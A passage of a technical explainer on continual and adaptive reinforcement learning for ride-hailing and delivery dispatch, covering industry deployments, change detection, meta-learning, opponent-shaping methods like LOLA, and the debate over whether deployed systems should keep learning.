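| II | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| III | 3.1% | 2.9% | 4.2% |

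The new version clearly beat the frozen network in two cities and roughly tied with it in the third, where riders cancelled most often. The frozen network still achieved at least two-thirds of the new version's gain in every city. Each figure is an average over only three simulated days.

### Slower updates and narrower controls

The largest deployment, described in Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, covers more than 400 cities and retrains a value network once a week on recent trips and idle periods. The engineers avoided online learning, which would update values in real time, because they prioritized stability. In switchback tests, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. These gains can't be ranked against Lyft's or DiDi's because each company started from a different matcher.

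Weekly training can learn that Friday evenings are busy, but it can't respond in time to a surge in demand from an unexpected concert. As a faster safeguard, Uber compares the values the network predicts with what drivers went on to earn, and the matcher automatically gives those values less weight if accuracy drops. Uber also uses the values to match and reposition autonomous vehicles, and is exploring real-time updates.

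In DoorDash's system, described in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026), a conventional optimizer assigns couriers, and a learned policy adjusts only the optimizer's weight on fast delivery. For each store, the policy multiplies that weight by one of five values from 0.8 to 1.2. A lower weight leads couriers to carry more orders together.

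In a two-week test across about 4,000 regions, the share of orders delivered in batches rose by half a percentage point from 47.5%, and courier time per delivery fell by 1.3 seconds from 1,163. Delivery times did not change significantly. The gains are tiny, but the narrow range of multipliers also limits the damage from a bad choice. The policy reacts to backlogs and courier shortages every 20 seconds, but its training ends before deployment. Wu and colleagues caution that its reliability depends heavily on market conditions staying stable afterwards.

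Two DiDi papers from 2026 change what the dispatcher learns. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces separate steps for predicting, scoring and matching with one network that builds the whole assignment, and DiDi has deployed this network. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) is about when to delay a match in the hope of a better one, and DiDi tested it in five Brazilian cities in June.

### Detecting a change and switching models

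Constant updating gradually overwrites old estimates, even when the old conditions will return the next morning. A platform can instead store several models and switch between them when the data change. To detect a change, it asks whether two separate descriptions, one for the data before time $t$ and one for the data after, fit much better than a single one:

$$G(t)=\log L_{\text{before}}+\log L_{\text{after}}-\log L_{\text{all}}$$

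Each $L$ is the probability of the data under the best-fitting description. If the largest $G(t)$ exceeds a threshold, the platform declares that a change occurred at that $t$.

Suppose an area receives 10 requests in each of three ten-minute periods and then 20 in each period after that. If requests follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random arrivals, $G$ is 2.7 after the first busy period and 4.2 after the second. With a threshold of 3, the platform detects the change after 20 minutes. A threshold of 2.5 would detect it after 10 minutes, but would also react to a single period that was unusually busy by chance. Choosing the threshold therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the step size.

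*AdaPool* (Haliem, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2021) applies the idea to shared rides in a New York simulation with up to 8,000 vehicles. The method keeps seven repositioning models, trained on data from June 2016. In a test on a week in July, it accepted about 10–15% more requests than a non-adaptive method. Switching between models doesn't account for the whole difference, because the two methods also matched passengers and planned routes differently.

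On weekdays, AdaPool detected changes at around 5–7 a.m., noon, 4–6 p.m. and 8–9 p.m. This suggests the detector works, but most of these changes are predictable from the time of day, so a policy that includes the time in its state needs no detector for them. Change detection is more useful for unscheduled events, but the published algorithm moves to the next model in a fixed cycle, so a sudden storm at noon could make it switch to the evening rush model.

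### Training a policy to adapt quickly

Meta-learning trains one policy on many environments to perform well after a little experience in each. Suppose the morning rush runs north in half of all cities and south in the other half. A policy trained for the average city would split its cars between the two directions, while a meta-learned policy could observe the first few hundred requests and then position its cars for that city's direction.

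*Graph Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Transferable Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand* (Gammelli et al., 2022) presents a policy for robotaxi fleets that keeps adapting after deployment. Its network uses recent experience to adjust quickly to a new city. In simulation, it came close to the best attainable performance in cities it had not trained on, and it coped better with special events and congestion. However, its ability to adapt depends on the range of cities used in training. Training that covers only simple differences between cities would not prepare the policy to recognize a transit strike.

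*RideSkill* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) involves no learning after deployment. Before deployment, a large language model writes and repeatedly improves short programs, called skills, that score pairings of vehicles and orders. For example, one skill might score nearer cars higher, while another does the same for smaller detours. Another program, the combiner, blends up to three skills for each vehicle according to the fleet size, the waiting orders and the platform's current goal. Dispatch then runs these fixed programs without calling the language model.

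A third program repositions idle vehicles one at a time. After sending a car to an area, it lowers that area's remaining demand before choosing where to send the next one. This prevents the crowding that occurs when identical vehicles choose at once.

The researchers tested RideSkill in Manhattan with fleets of 200 to 1,500 vehicles and speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. The learned methods in the comparison had trained only with 1,000 vehicles at 35 km/h, while RideSkill had trained on randomized conditions. These are average rewards, with RideSkill's repositioning switched off because the other methods have none:

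| Method | Different hours | Different fleet sizes | Different speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest car | 6,051 | 5,288 | 6,701 |
| Best learned baseline | 6,850 | 5,761 | 7,165 |
| RideSkill | 7,221 | 7,517 | 8,904 |

RideSkill's lead over the best learned baseline grew from 5% across ordinary hours to 30% across different fleet sizes. The frozen baseline still kept most of its own lead over the nearest-car rule, which involves no training, with that lead falling only from 13% to 9% in the unfamiliar conditions. RideSkill gained mainly by shortening detours to about 0.2 minutes, compared with 2.7 for the baseline. It served slightly fewer requests than the baseline when fleet sizes changed.

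RideSkill can react only to changes that appear in its inputs. If drivers start refusing long trips, an online learner will eventually detect lower earnings, but fixed programs will keep recommending those trips unless their inputs include refusals.

### Anticipating other learners

All these methods respond after conditions have changed. If the change comes from another learner, an agent may be able to predict it. The simplest approach is to infer the other agent's strategy. In the two-driver example, a driver who has seen the other go to cell 1 on 18 of the last 20 occasions can estimate a 90% chance that the other will go there again, and stay where she is. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie et al., 2020) trained a robot to predict how its opponent would change strategy from one round to the next, including in air hockey. The main tests involved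 one other agent.

Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts the other agent's next update and takes into account how one's own behaviour will affect it. Agent 1 changes its policy in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\eta\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The first term is ordinary learning with agent 2 held fixed. The second term accounts for how a change in agent 1's policy alters agent 2's next learning step, of size $\eta$, and how that step affects agent 1's return.

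Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that drivers 1 and 2 go to cell 1. The first term is $3.8-4.4q$ and the second is $19.36\,\eta p$. If both probabilities are 50% and $\eta$ is 0.1, the first term is 1.6 and the second adds about 0.97. The second term gives driver 1 an extra reason to go, because the more she goes, the more driver 2 learns to stay away. Against an ordinary learner, driver 1 ends up always going and earns 17.8 yuan, while driver 2 stays and earns 14.

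If both drivers use LOLA and start from similar probabilities, each tries to push the other out, and both end up always going, for a total of 26.8 yuan. Two ordinary learners that start slightly apart end with one going and one staying, for a total of 31.8 yuan. Letcher and colleagues described this kind of failure in 2019, calling it arrogant behaviour, and proposed a more stable version of LOLA that uses less of the second term when it conflicts with ordinary learning.

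LOLA's best-known success is in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two ordinary learners usually end up betraying each other, but two LOLA agents learn to cooperate as long as the other does. Meta-MAPG (Kim et al., 2021) accounts for several future learning updates, including the agent's own as well as the other's. Its main tests also used two agents.

Later experiments used somewhat larger groups. *Leading the Pack* (Souly et al., 2023) tested such methods with three to five players and found that their advantage shrank as players were added. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque et al., 2024) reports success with seven agents that share a renewable resource. None of these experiments involved dispatch.

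Opponent-shaping methods such as LOLA are unlikely to help individual drivers, since one driver among thousands has almost no influence on what the others learn. They are better suited to a market with two or three platforms. However, LOLA in its basic form requires the rival's policy and objective, which a platform would have to estimate from prices and waiting times. Passengers could also be worse off if two platforms learned to cooperate by charging higher prices.

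### The case for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that most deployed systems should keep learning. Their argument covers what they call measurable deployment, in which the system still receives a reward signal after launch but its world is too complex for it to reach the best policy. They give several reasons why such a world keeps changing, including outside shifts, the system's own effects, revised goals and situations that never occurred in training. A frozen policy then gets worse until someone retrains it, and the cycle repeats. A policy that keeps learning could use the reward signal to adapt between retrainings.

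Two main examples of policies that keep adapting after deployment come from Lyft and Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code. Cursor Tab collects users' reactions and updates its model every 1.5 to 2 hours. One update led it to make 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them.

Formally, a continual learning problem is one in which the best agents never stop learning. Behdin and colleagues note that whether a problem fits this definition depends on which policies the agent can represent. For example, a dispatch policy that takes the time of day as an input doesn't have to relearn each day how demand changes from morning to night. Some of the benefit of continual learning can therefore come from better inputs. In the Manhattan test, a policy trained on July demand gained at most about 1% in revenue when it was retrained for other months.

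The paper also concedes that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain. Its objection is mainly to retraining that depends on human judgement about when and how to update. Uber's weekly schedule lies between the two. A comparison of weekly and constant updates would settle much of the practical disagreement, but neither the Lyft trial nor the Uber tests included one.

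Constant updates can make a policy forget what it learned earlier. With a step size of 0.1, an old estimate keeps about a tenth of its original weight after 22 new outcomes, and a neural network can lose what it learned about rush hour while it trains on nighttime data. Lyft's separate parts for different times of day and AdaPool's stored models reduce this forgetting. Combining a slow estimate of the usual pattern with a fast correction for today also reduces it.

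A dispatcher that keeps learning also needs to explore, because it learns only about the matches it makes. Liu and colleagues exclude pairings that DiDi never offered from the part of training that predicts acceptances and cancellations. If a few bad evenings push the estimate of an area's value too low, the platform sends fewer cars there and collects less of the evidence that would correct the estimate. Random actions solve this, but they can give real customers worse service. DoorDash limited its random choices to 0.5% of regions in any two-hour window, about 20 regions at a time, over two rounds of roughly two days. This produced about 3.5 million records, but a system that never stops learning might need to explore indefinitely.

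Auditing also becomes harder, because the policy keeps changing after it has been tested. A switchback experiment can still evaluate the learning rule, but not every policy the rule may later produce. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to trust an algorithm that changes itself, and an early version at Lyft recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. Behdin and colleagues argue, however, that frozen policies also become unsafe as the world changes. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy. Uber already uses this kind of protection when it automatically reduces the values' influence.

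Their reply is less convincing when several systems adapt to each other. Their list of changes doesn't include other learners separately, but each system that keeps learning makes conditions less stable for the rest. The ten drivers who followed yesterday's earnings adapted constantly and earned less than if they had never learned. Central matching prevents this within one fleet, but nothing prevents it between fleets. Uber and Lyft operate in many of the same American cities, and one updates its system weekly while the other updates constantly. Each company's tests switched only its own matching on and off for hours at a time, which is too short to show how the other's system would learn to respond.
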